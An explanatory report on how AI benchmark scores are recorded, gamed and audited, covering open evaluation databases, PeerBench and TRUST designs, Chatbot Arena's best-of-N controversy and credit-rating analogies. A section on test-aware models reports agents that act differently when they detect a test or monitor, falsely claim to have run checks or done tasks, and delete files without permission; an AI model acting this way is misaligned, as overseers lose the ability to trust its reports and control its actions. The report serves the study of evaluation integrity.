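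Some of these disagreements may come from errors in matching. Reuel and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that their software had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. In one case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% on a test of general knowledge, while another evaluator, Arcadia Impact, gave it 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two evaluators may not have tested the same model.

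The figure for missing settings may overstate the problem. Some details may appear in the original papers but not in the database, and some recent models don't let users set the temperature. But an entry can pass the check without including the prompt, which anyone repeating the test would also need.

Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks. Outsiders may be more active in testing safety, but Stanford HAI found that developers seldom publish safety scores, which would also make the figure low. The Every Eval Ever database mostly covers capability, and none of the 25 benchmarks with the most entries is mainly a safety test.

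### Scores from the public on Hugging Face

Hugging Face launched its own system for collecting scores in February 2026. In the title of its launch post, *Community Evals* (2026), the company said it was "done trusting black-box leaderboards over the community". The system is running, but the company still calls it a work in progress.

According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, anyone can propose a score for any model on the site. They need only give the benchmark, the task and the score, which is far less than Every Eval Ever requires. The score appears on the model's page with a "community" label while the proposal is open. It gets a "verified" label if the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with a standard testing tool. Each benchmark has a leaderboard of these scores, and anyone can download the data and build their own rankings, as Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark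 Leaderboard Data* explains.

The "verified" label makes an invented score much harder to pass off as real, but it doesn't show that the test was any good or that the model hadn't trained on the questions. The system also offers little on closed models such as Claude, because their developers don't host them on Hugging Face. The owner of a model's page can normally close other people's proposals, so a developer may be able to remove an unwelcome score. Hugging Face still decides which benchmarks to admit.

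Every Eval Ever, Evaluation Cards and Hugging Face's system all hold results, and researchers have already used Every Eval Ever's data to study how benchmarks become saturated. PeerBench and TRUST would go further, but they are still mostly proposals.

### PeerBench and its scoring rule

A record that accepts everything will include bad tests. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, suggest having volunteers rate each test, so that better tests count for more. They compare their design, PeerBench, to a supervised exam.

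On PeerBench, a contributor writes a secret test and a program to score it, and commits to both so that neither can change later. The contributor runs the test on every registered model. PeerBench randomly assigns at least three reviewers, who see small samples of the test and rate it −1, 0, 1 or 2. It averages their ratings, giving more weight to reviewers with better reputations. Later it retires the test and publishes the questions, answers and reviews for anyone to check.

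A model's score is the weighted average of its results:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where s is the model's score on a test and w is the weight of that test. The weight depends on the average rating, q, and on the contributor's reputation, r, which grows as they submit good tests:

w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, r/100))

Suppose a model takes three tests.

| Test | Rating (q) | Contributor's reputation (r) | Weight (w) | Model's score (s) |
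|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 200 | 2.0 | 60 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 90 |
| C | −1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Its score is (2 × 60 + 1 × 90 + 0 × 100) / 3 = 70. A plain average would give it 83.3 because test C, which the reviewers thought was worthless, would count as much as the other tests.

Suppose the developer has friends among the reviewers, who all have equal reputations. If one of the three reviewers of test C dishonestly rates it 2 instead of −1, the model's score rises to 72.7. If two do, it rises to 77.5, and if all three do, it rises to 80.9.

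Assigning reviewers at random makes collusion harder. If 10% of reviewers belong to the same dishonest group, the chance that at least two of the three reviewers come from it is about 3%. If the group makes up 30% of reviewers, the chance is about 22%. The group could improve its odds by building up its members' reputations over time, because PeerBench gives reviewers with high reputations priority when assigning new work.

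Reviewers earn reputation by agreeing with the consensus, and they can see one another's ratings. A lazy reviewer can therefore do well by copying the others, and an honest reviewer loses reputation by disagreeing with a dishonest majority. Wohnig and colleagues would also take deposits from reviewers and contributors and confiscate them for misconduct. Publishing old tests gives outsiders another chance to catch cheating, but by then the scores have already been in use.

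PeerBench has a prototype online, but the case for it is based on its design rather than on results. It isn't fully decentralised, because a central server assigns reviewers, publishes the leaderboards and can punish misconduct.

### How TRUST would stop developers erasing results

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a leaderboard from which nobody could delete a bad result. It relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing even one character of a file gives a different code, and working backwards from the code to the file is impractical. Publishing a hash therefore commits the publisher to the file's contents without revealing them.

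First, whoever supplies the test publishes its hash, so they can't swap the questions after seeing the results. The developer publishes a hash of its model and pays a deposit. Independent computers run the test, and auditors grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The scores then go onto a blockchain, a ledger that is copied across many computers and that no single owner can edit. If the developer withdraws its model, the score becomes invalid but stays visible to everyone.

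This would stop a developer from erasing a registered result, but not from testing 20 versions in private and registering only the best. It also works better for models that people can download. If the developer keeps a model's files to itself, customers can't calculate the hash to check that they are using the version that was tested. The developer would also have to copy those files to the computers running the test, which most companies would refuse to do.

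TRUST is designed to discourage collusion by rewarding auditors for accurate votes and taking part of their deposits for inaccurate ones. In an example by Huang and colleagues, an honest auditor expects to gain 3 units per item, while one who always votes wrongly expects to lose 4. But a developer could make voting wrongly more profitable with a bribe of more than 7 units per item. The system's guarantees also depend on fewer than a third of the auditors being dishonest. Huang and colleagues tested their method for auditing models' reasoning, but they describe the leaderboard only as a design.

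### Costs, false entries and dangerous tests

An open record mostly collects work that someone else has already paid for. About 71% of the entries in Every Eval Ever came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs would cost between about $4,000 and $368,000, depending mainly on which models people used and whether another model graded the answers. The estimate leaves out the cost of agent tests, repeated runs and human graders, so the true figure would be much higher. Sharing results avoids some of that expense, but it doesn't oblige anyone to test the next model.

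PeerBench and TRUST would have to pay for new tests. For PeerBench, Wohnig and colleagues suggest modest submission fees, some public funding, and perhaps NIST or MLCommons as host. Such a host would bring back the kind of institution that an open record is supposed to do without. TRUST would charge developers and pass 70% of the fees to auditors.

Someone also has to deal with false entries. Every Eval Ever's software checks an entry's format but not its accuracy, so a score of 59 mistyped as 95 could get through. If someone complains, the project's maintainers can ask for more details, mark the entry as disputed or replace it. They keep the original visible so that earlier research still makes sense. When two valid tests disagree, they keep both scores without choosing between them. For example, one early Llama model has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark because different software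 produced them.

These procedures are largely untried, since nobody had yet disputed an entry when Batzner and colleagues described them. They also depend on volunteers. Evaluation Cards promises to sort through urgent reports within 30 days, but a false score published when a model comes out could mislead buyers well before then.

Dangerous tests are the hardest to fit into an open record. After retiring a test, PeerBench publishes it along with the models' answers. For a test on biological weapons, that could mean publishing instructions for making them. Before then, the contributor, the reviewers and every developer whose model was tested would already have seen some of the test.

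Every Eval Ever accepts results from private tests and doesn't require the answers, so a compiler could record that a model failed 12% of a secret test on weapons, along with the settings and the margin of error. Readers could compare that score with others from the same test, but they couldn't check the grading or look for faulty questions. They would have to trust the compiler, or an independent body that had seen the material, as the STREAM standard allows.

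## How developers can distort scores, and what a compiler can do about it

An open record keeps whatever results people add, so it can't stop a developer from inflating a score beforehand. A developer can train a model on the test, submit a special version, or test many versions and publish only the best result. Models may also behave better when they detect a test, even if no developer intended it. Compilers have remedies for most of this, but each one takes money or time, or makes the scores harder for outsiders to check.

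### Training on the test

Contamination often happens by accident. Developers train their models on text from much of the internet, which includes many benchmark questions and their answers. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early sign of contamination. GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, but none of ten recent ones. The sample is small, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

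Safety scores can rise for the same reason. A model trained to refuse published requests for help with crimes may still help a criminal who words the request differently.

A developer can also raise its score by training on material that merely resembles the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured this effect with data from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. They trained three copies of a small model, varying only how many of the training examples came from Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, and had GPT-4o judge each reply against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

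| Training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU fell slightly. The model had apparently learned little beyond what Arena's users ask and like. Arena's operator objects that ArenaHard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much in live votes. The objection is fair as to the size of the effect, but a developer could still expect some benefit.

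A developer that holds last month's prompts from live voting already has part of next month's test, although the new prompts that users write every day should make live voting harder to train for. Singh and colleagues also examined 197,217 prompts that Arena sent between November 2024 and April 2025 to Cohere, the AI company where most of them work. Removing duplicates cut the number by a fifth on average, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January.

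### Submitting a special version

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. One of them, Maverick, rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, but Meta had submitted a different version from the one people could download. It had customised the submitted version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters.

In a response reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of its rules did not match what it expected from developers. The operator released more than 2,000 of the votes with the replies they were based on, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to update its rules.

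Anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its rank got a different model from the one people had voted for, although the votes were genuine and Meta had put the word "experimental" in the ranked version's name. A developer could distort a safety score the same way, by submitting a model with stricter filters than its customers get. An added filter raised Mistral Large from Fair to Good on AILuminate, but MLCommons listed the model both with and without the filter.

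### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer can inflate its score by testing several versions in private, or one version several times, and publishing only the best result. This selective disclosure is possible even if the developer never trains on the test and releases exactly the version it submitted. Chatbot Arena is the best-documented case.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the project in 2023. It later took the name LMArena and then Arena, and is now a company with an annualised run rate of $100 million. A user types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank players in sports. It gives each model i a strength π and assumes that

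probability that i beats j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like chess ratings, where a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of votes. The leaderboard ranks models by user preference, not safety. A model could gain votes by flattering people or by answering a question it should have refused.

Singh and colleagues combined data on about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They used records published by Arena, the leaderboard's history, data from Cohere's own models, and 5,800 votes they collected from the site between January and March 2025. Those 5,800 votes included some for models under code names. The researchers asked each code-named model who had made it, and attributed it to a company if it kept giving the same answer. Models can be wrong about who made them, so the counts are estimates.

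They found 27 private versions from Meta this way in the months before Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta versions appeared on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories.

They also found large differences in how much of Arena's data each developer received. When Arena sends a prompt to a model through the developer's API, the developer can keep the prompt. Google received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Developers with more private versions receive more prompts, and Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of votes on the day it was shown most, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially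 listed only 47 as retired.

Singh and colleagues submitted some of Cohere's models to see what a developer could gain from private testing. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. These were small experiments, and Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticises, as Singh and colleagues disclose. But the advantage of choosing the better score follows from simple arithmetic.

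### The gain from the best of N

Suppose a developer tests N versions that are equally good. Each result is the true level plus random noise, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Measure the noise in units of s and call two such draws a and b. The larger one is

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The first term averages zero. The difference a − b is normal with standard deviation √2, so its average size is √2 × √(2/π) = 2/√π. Half of that is 1/√π, or about 0.56. On average, the better of two results lies 0.56s above the true level, even though the two versions are equally good.

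For larger N, the chance that every draw falls below z is Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single draw does. The average of the highest draw is then

N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz,

where φ is the normal density. The intervals around Cohere's scores were roughly ±20 points, or about two standard deviations, so s = 10 is a reasonable value.

| Versions tested | Expected gain | Gain if s = 10 points |
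|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.85s | 8.5 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 11.6 |
| 27 | 2.0s | 20 |

Testing five versions privately already raises a developer's score more than half as much as testing 27, so a generous limit on private tests would still allow much of the distortion.

The developer gains more if the versions' true levels differ. If those levels have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise is still 10, the results have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4. The highest-scoring of the 27 versions will then score about 45 points above the average version. About 36 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that version, and the other nine are luck.

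### The operator's reply

LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals around the two identical Aya models overlap, so the experiment gives no reason to think the ranking treats them as different. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that publishes only the higher score, 1,069, still benefits from the noise.

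LMArena also argued that the gain is small, estimating that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 50 normal draws is about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so this estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, half what Cohere's intervals suggest. On LMArena's figures, luck would have added about 10 points for Meta's 27 versions instead of 20.

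The paper's simulations gave much larger gains, of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures are inconsistent, since more versions should bring a larger gain. With a spread of s = 10, the gains would be about 15 points from ten versions and 19 points from 20. LMArena is right that the simulated gain depends mainly on the spread the researchers chose.

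The two sides disagree about whether private testing is wrong because they disagree about what the leaderboard is for. The operators wrote on X that if testing helps developers suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing", The Decoder reported. This defends the 36 points in the example above, provided the developer releases the winning version, but not the nine points that came from luck. A version that Arena's voters prefer may also be no better in other respects, including the safety that an MLCommons-style buyer wants.

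LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as LMArena had room to test. It also said that it had tested nine of Cohere's unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI. But it promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the old wording did not make this clear.

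The dispute over data is partly about which models count as open. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting only 8.8%. In the paper, fully open-source models have 8.9% and open-weight models 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that large companies often have several of them.

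### What Arena changed

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the newest rules, which meet some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations but not the one they considered most urgent.

| Recommendation | Arena's present rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version, with no withdrawals | Arena gives the results for an unreleased model to its developer in private, and the developer may withdraw the model early |
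| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers may test several versions, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such rule; Arena may retire a model if, for example, the developer has a newer one in the same series |
| Show models in the way that reduces uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments |
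| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has done more about special versions. To get a launch-day score for a model that is on Arena before its release, a developer must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. It must also publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) for the test of a public model. This option no longer appears in the newest rules.

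Arena marks the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. How well this corrects for luck depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. Suppose luck adds 20 points to a model's score over 3,000 votes before release, and the model then receives 2,000 new votes. If Arena pools all the votes, about 12 of the 20 points remain. If it counts only the new votes, the expected gain from luck is zero. Arena has shown that it can leave out older votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards in July 2026 using only votes from 1 July onwards, though it gave no reason.

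The changelog also records corrections unrelated to developers. In May 2026, for example, Arena adjusted for voters' tendency to favour the reply on the left in one type of vote. Since November 2025 Arena has also published the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have, which makes it harder to present a lead of a few points as a victory.

### From popularity to safety

In October 2026 Arena also began publishing safety scores, in an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions in which people used them as agents. The index measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*.

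In December, Arena released a preview of a leaderboard for agents that receive dangerous requests. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) describes the method. Arena chose 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to 15 open-weight models five times, in a test environment with no internet connection. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Over five tries, they complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests. A developer allowed to publish the best of five runs would hide the failures that an attacker looks for by trying repeatedly.

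Choosing the best of N results can improve the score on any such test. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 4% of prompts, and each private test uses 1,000 new prompts. The standard deviation of the result is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or 0.62 percentage points, so the best of 27 results would be about 2.8%. On MLCommons' scale, with a reference system at 2%, this would raise the grade from Fair to Good. With 12,000 prompts per test, the best result would be about 3.6%, which is still Fair. A larger test reduces the effect of luck but costs more to run and grade.

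### Models that notice the test

When a model behaves differently in a test, its developer may not have expected it. Mantas Mazeika, who helped write CheatBench, told IT Brew that models detect that someone is monitoring them, and that developers may inadvertently train them to evade monitors because doing so is the most efficient way to earn a reward. He said researchers had discussed this problem for years, but it was mainly theoretical until recently.

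Singapore AISI (2026) and its South Korean counterpart tested how three agents handled private data, using AI models as the users and simulated tools. Reviewers noted "simulation-aware behavior", along with agents that claimed to have done one thing when they had done another. These findings were qualitative, so a compiler can't use them to calculate how much to adjust a score.

The error could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of tasks it recognises as tests, and it recognises 60% of a compiler's tasks. Its measured rate will be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10%, or 4.6%, less than half the true rate. Running more of the same tasks would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 10%. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't help either, since a model can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen.

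One response is to make tests more realistic. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) uses 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools, and users who gradually increase the pressure. People checked that the scenarios seemed realistic. This should remove the most obvious signs that a scenario is a test, but a model may detect details that people overlook.

Arena's Alignment Index avoids the problem more directly by using sessions in which people used agents for real work. It recorded agents deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks they hadn't. But a compiler that relies on real use can't choose the tasks, and models that receive harder work may look worse. The compiler also learns about a failure only after it has happened to someone, so this method is unsuitable for the most serious dangers.

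### Secret questions and public designs

A held-out test set is the usual defence against contamination, and it also makes a special version harder to prepare. Truong and colleagues draw on economic models to explain why some secrecy can help. Suppose a compiler weights one test at 0.8 and another at 0.2 but doesn't reveal which is which, and a developer has enough staff to raise its results by ten points in total. If the developer puts all its effort into one test, its combined score rises by either eight points or two, but if it divides the effort equally, the score is certain to rise by five. The average gain is the same, so a cautious developer will work on both.

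Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such conclusions depend on the assumptions. The case for publishing a clear rule is stronger if developers would respond by making their models safer rather than gaming the test.

The greatest drawback of secrecy is lost trust, because outsiders can't check the questions or the grading, or find out whether a favoured company has seen the test. If the test had been secret, no outsider could have found the blank replies behind Pythia's zero score on HELM. Truong and colleagues also warn that a private compiler that sells access or advice could shape a test to suit its customers.

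Under one proposal, the compiler would keep a benchmark's questions and answers secret, but publish what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, works this way. Its publisher keeps questions still in use secret, but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades.

| Benchmark | Content | Design | Truong and colleagues' rating of trust |
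|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face recognition test | Secret test data | Published protocols, few details of tasks | High |
| Scale AI's SEAL | Secret datasets | Only broad categories public | Moderate |
| Stanford's HELM | Public | Public | High |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from users | Public ranking method, partly open data | Medium to high |

These ratings are the judgements of Truong and colleagues, most of whom work at Stanford, which developed HELM. Their comparison of NIST and Scale AI is still useful. Both organisations keep their data secret, but the researchers trust NIST more, partly because it is a neutral government body. So it matters who holds the secret data, as well as how much the compiler explains.

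The SAT comparison is weaker for safety because a compiler has few real-world outcomes against which to check a score, whereas a university can wait a year and see whether students with high scores got good grades. Publishing the design therefore earns less trust than it does for the SAT. Truong and colleagues would also let a compiler hide its aggregation rule, although they say elsewhere that the compiler should explain how it derives scores. Hiding the rule would be a mistake for a public comparison, because an average and a worst-case score can rank the same models in opposite orders.

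Testing a model through an API also limits secrecy, because the compiler sends every question to the developer's computers, where the company may be able to store it. A held-out set of questions is therefore most secret before its first use. A compiler can avoid this risk with open-weight models by running them on its own machines, but for closed models it has to rely on the developer's promises or keep replacing the questions.

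A compiler can also publish part of a test. Scale AI's *Fortress*, which tests models on requests related to terrorism, weapons and crime, has more than 1,010 prompts, of which 500 are public. Outsiders can judge the quality of the public prompts, and the compiler can compare a model's results on the public and private ones. If a model gave harmful replies to 3% of the public prompts and 12% of the private ones, contamination would be a likely explanation, provided the two sets were equally difficult. Fortress also pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one, so a model trained to refuse everything on these topics would do badly on the harmless prompts.

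### Publishing every submission

If compilers published every submission, as Singh and colleagues recommend, readers could see that a score was the best of 27 and discount it, and developers would have less reason to try so many versions. The policy needs no secrecy and requires very little from a compiler.

Developers would bear most of the burden, because they would have to reveal unfinished models and poor results that they may since have fixed. Some would submit nothing until the final version was ready, so the public would lose the benefit of outside testing when a model is easiest to repair. A developer could also test several versions privately on a similar benchmark, such as ArenaHard, and submit only the best one. Even the permanent ledger proposed for TRUST couldn't record those private tests unless someone registered them.

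A milder rule would let developers test privately, but require the compiler to publish the number of attempts and to score the released version on new questions. The final score then wouldn't depend on a lucky earlier attempt. Readers still wouldn't see bad results from the private tests, but those would belong to versions that nobody can use.

### Testing what the public gets

To avoid testing a special version of a model, a compiler can wait until release and use an ordinary customer account, or download the public files if the model is open-weight. Either method is stronger than a written promise, because the compiler doesn't have to trust the developer about which version it is testing.

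The score then arrives after people have started using the model. A developer can also change a closed model's filters or system prompt the following week, so the compiler has to repeat at least part of the test to keep the score valid. Testing 30 models every month instead of once a year means 360 rounds a year instead of 30. The compiler can reduce this work by rerunning a small random sample of the test and repeating the full test only if the results have changed.

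### Rewording and replacing the questions

Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones, and it stops a model from scoring well just by memorising the published text. EuroSafeAI took this approach, but about one in six of its sampled rewrites no longer tested the original harm, so people have to check the new versions. Even good rewrites offer little protection if the developer has trained the model on many variations of the same request.

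New questions offer more protection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends tests with new questions every month, tests that a program generates as the model takes them, and held-out sets under strict access controls. Compilers also need new questions to replace saturated benchmarks.

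The drawback is that scores from different months come from different tests. If a model scores 80 in March and its successor scores 85 in April, the new model may be safer or the April questions may be easier. Singh and colleagues simulated a related problem with four models and 2,000 votes, changing the mix of tasks halfway through. When they withdrew one model at that point, two models were ranked too low and the other two too high, compared with a run in which all four stayed.

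A compiler can reduce this problem by giving each new set of questions to several older models as well. If all of them score five points higher in April than in March, the April questions are probably easier. But the compiler has to pay for those extra tests every time, and developers often withdraw old models from their APIs.

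## Whether competition between compilers makes scores more honest

Every defence against gaming uses up money, time or a developer's goodwill, so compilers need an incentive to adopt one. Supporters of having several compilers expect competition to provide it, because a compiler that lets developers inflate their results should lose readers to a stricter rival if readers choose which scores to trust. Supporters of a single body expect competition to favour lenient compilers, which would get more attention if developers choose which compiler to work with or which score to advertise.

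Both effects can act on the same compiler, and there is little evidence from AI about which is stronger. Economists have much more evidence on credit ratings, which grade borrowers from AAA down to D on how likely they are to repay. Two American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business, and they earn most of their money from the borrowers they rate. When rivals challenged them, economists could compare ratings from before and after.

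### Shopping among honest compilers

Meta tested many versions of a model with one compiler, Chatbot Arena. In score shopping, a developer instead compares many compilers' results for one version and uses the best result. The developer can gain from this even if all the compilers are honest.

In a 2009 theory by the economists Skreta and Veldkamp, each rating agency gives an unbiased forecast of what an asset is worth, but forecasts contain errors. The issuer (the company or bank selling the asset) publishes the most favourable one, so the ratings that investors see are too high on average. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, yet the upward bias appeared only in the years before the financial crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute the change to more complex assets. Agencies tend to agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by choosing among their ratings, but they can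 differ widely about a complicated bundle of mortgages.

A developer whose model is scored by several compilers could gain by quoting only the best score. The best of three equally noisy results is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the truth. Suppose three compilers score a model whose true safety level is 80 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 4 points in their errors. The developer's best score will be 83.4 on average. If only one compiler has tested a rival model with a true level of 82, the rival's score will be 82 on average, so the less safe model will usually look safer.

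Shopping also weakens pass marks. If a buyer requires a score of at least 85, a model with a true level of 80 has about an 11% chance of reaching it with one compiler and about a 28% chance with at least one of three.

A reader who knew that the developer had picked the best of three scores could subtract 3.4 points. But a reader can't tell from an advertisement with one score how many others the developer left out.

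If the compilers' errors had a standard deviation of only 1 point, the gain would be less than a point. Safety scores are more like the complicated mortgage bundles, because compilers make random errors and also disagree about what to measure. A developer such as xAI, which did well with EuroSafeAI and failed with the Future of Life Institute, can see which compiler's method suits it, so it doesn't need a random error in its favor.

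### Why one rater can inform better than two

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds agencies that may lie and investors who may believe them. In the model, an agency gets an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad and proposes a rating to the issuer, which pays only if it wants the rating published. Sophisticated investors understand this and treat a missing rating as bad news. Trusting investors take published ratings at face value and learn nothing from a missing one. If an agency lies and the investment then defaults, investors ignore that agency's later ratings.

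To see the effect of a second agency, suppose both agencies are honest, each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and half of all investments are good.

| What the agencies find | How often | What the issuer publishes | True chance that the investment is good | What a trusting investor believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say good | 34% | Both ratings | 94% | 94% |
| One says good, one says bad | 32% | The good rating only | 50% | 80% |
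| Both say bad | 34% | Nothing | 6% | 50% |

With one rating agency, a bad investment gets a good rating 20% of the time. With two, it gets at least one good rating 36% of the time. Sophisticated investors still benefit from the second agency, because they can infer that an issuer showing only one good rating is hiding a bad one. Trusting investors don't make that inference, so they overpay whenever the agencies disagree.

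Bolton and colleagues found that two rating agencies served the market worse than one over a broad range of assumptions, provided there were enough trusting investors to make shopping for ratings worthwhile. In a two-period version of the model, where an agency's reputation depended on its future business, a single agency always served the market better.

In this model, competition doesn't necessarily make each agency more dishonest. A single agency can charge more for a false good rating than either of two rivals, because a second good rating is worth less to the issuer than the first. But the single agency also has more future business to lose if investors catch it. Much of the harm from competition comes from the issuer's ability to hide a bad rating.

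Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend changing how issuers pay and having agencies disclose every rating they produce. In the example, a trusting investor who saw both ratings would correctly put the chance at 50%. They acknowledge that disclosure would stop only open shopping. An AI developer could still shop in private, for instance by trying several compilers' public practice questions before deciding which compiler to approach.

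### What happened when Fitch grew

Fitch, which competes with the credit rating agencies S&P and Moody's, issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in the typical American industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used those differences to study how S&P and Moody's responded. They calculated Fitch's share of ratings in each industry from about 1.1 million bond ratings issued between 1995 and 2006.

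Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings rose. A one-standard-deviation increase in Fitch's share (14 percentage points) was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same firms over time and controlled for their finances, the figure fell to about one in nine and was less certain statistically. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

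The ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, when Fitch's market share was at the 25th percentile, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as investment grade. When Fitch's share was at the 75th percentile, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Ratings also matched bond prices less closely where competition was stronger.

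Ratings shopping probably doesn't explain these results, because S&P and Moody's rate almost every corporate bond sold to the American public, even if the issuer refuses to pay. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, and so gave it less reason to protect that reputation. Ratings rose more for heavily indebted firms, which care most about their ratings, as one would expect if the agencies were giving in to issuers.

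Fitch might instead have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising anyway. Becker and Milbourn looked for signs of this and found that Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's borrowing or profits. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used the same measure of competition and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after allowing for industry effects that researchers can't observe directly. So it is uncertain whether competition from Fitch raised ratings at all. Becker and Milbourn also have a striking result on a separate question, whether competition made ratings worse at predicting default.

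Studies of other markets also show mixed results. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers government credit ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did, although DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient.

When S&P began rating insurance companies in competition with A.M. Best, it applied stricter standards. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* argues that a single agency puts sellers of differing quality in the same grade, which creates an opportunity for a rival. The best insurers in each grade have a reason to seek a stricter agency that will distinguish them from the rest. An AI developer with unusually good safeguards might likewise prefer a strict compiler, as long as buyers know which compilers are strict.

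### A rival that works for investors

Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency, sells its ratings to investors. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. According to the CFA Institute's summary of the paper (2014), the data included about 12,000 observations of 588 firms between 1999 and 2011.

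S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in a firm's credit risk, which Xia estimated with a standard model of default. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades in the three days around each announcement, which suggests that the downgrades carried more information. The reaction to upgrades was not statistically significant.

S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. Xia takes this as evidence that S&P wasn't simply copying its rival. Some of the pattern could come from the two agencies reacting to the same bad news at different speeds, but that wouldn't explain why S&P became more responsive than before. An agency loses more reputation by missing a failure than by missing an improvement, so a lower rating from a rival is a greater threat than a higher one.

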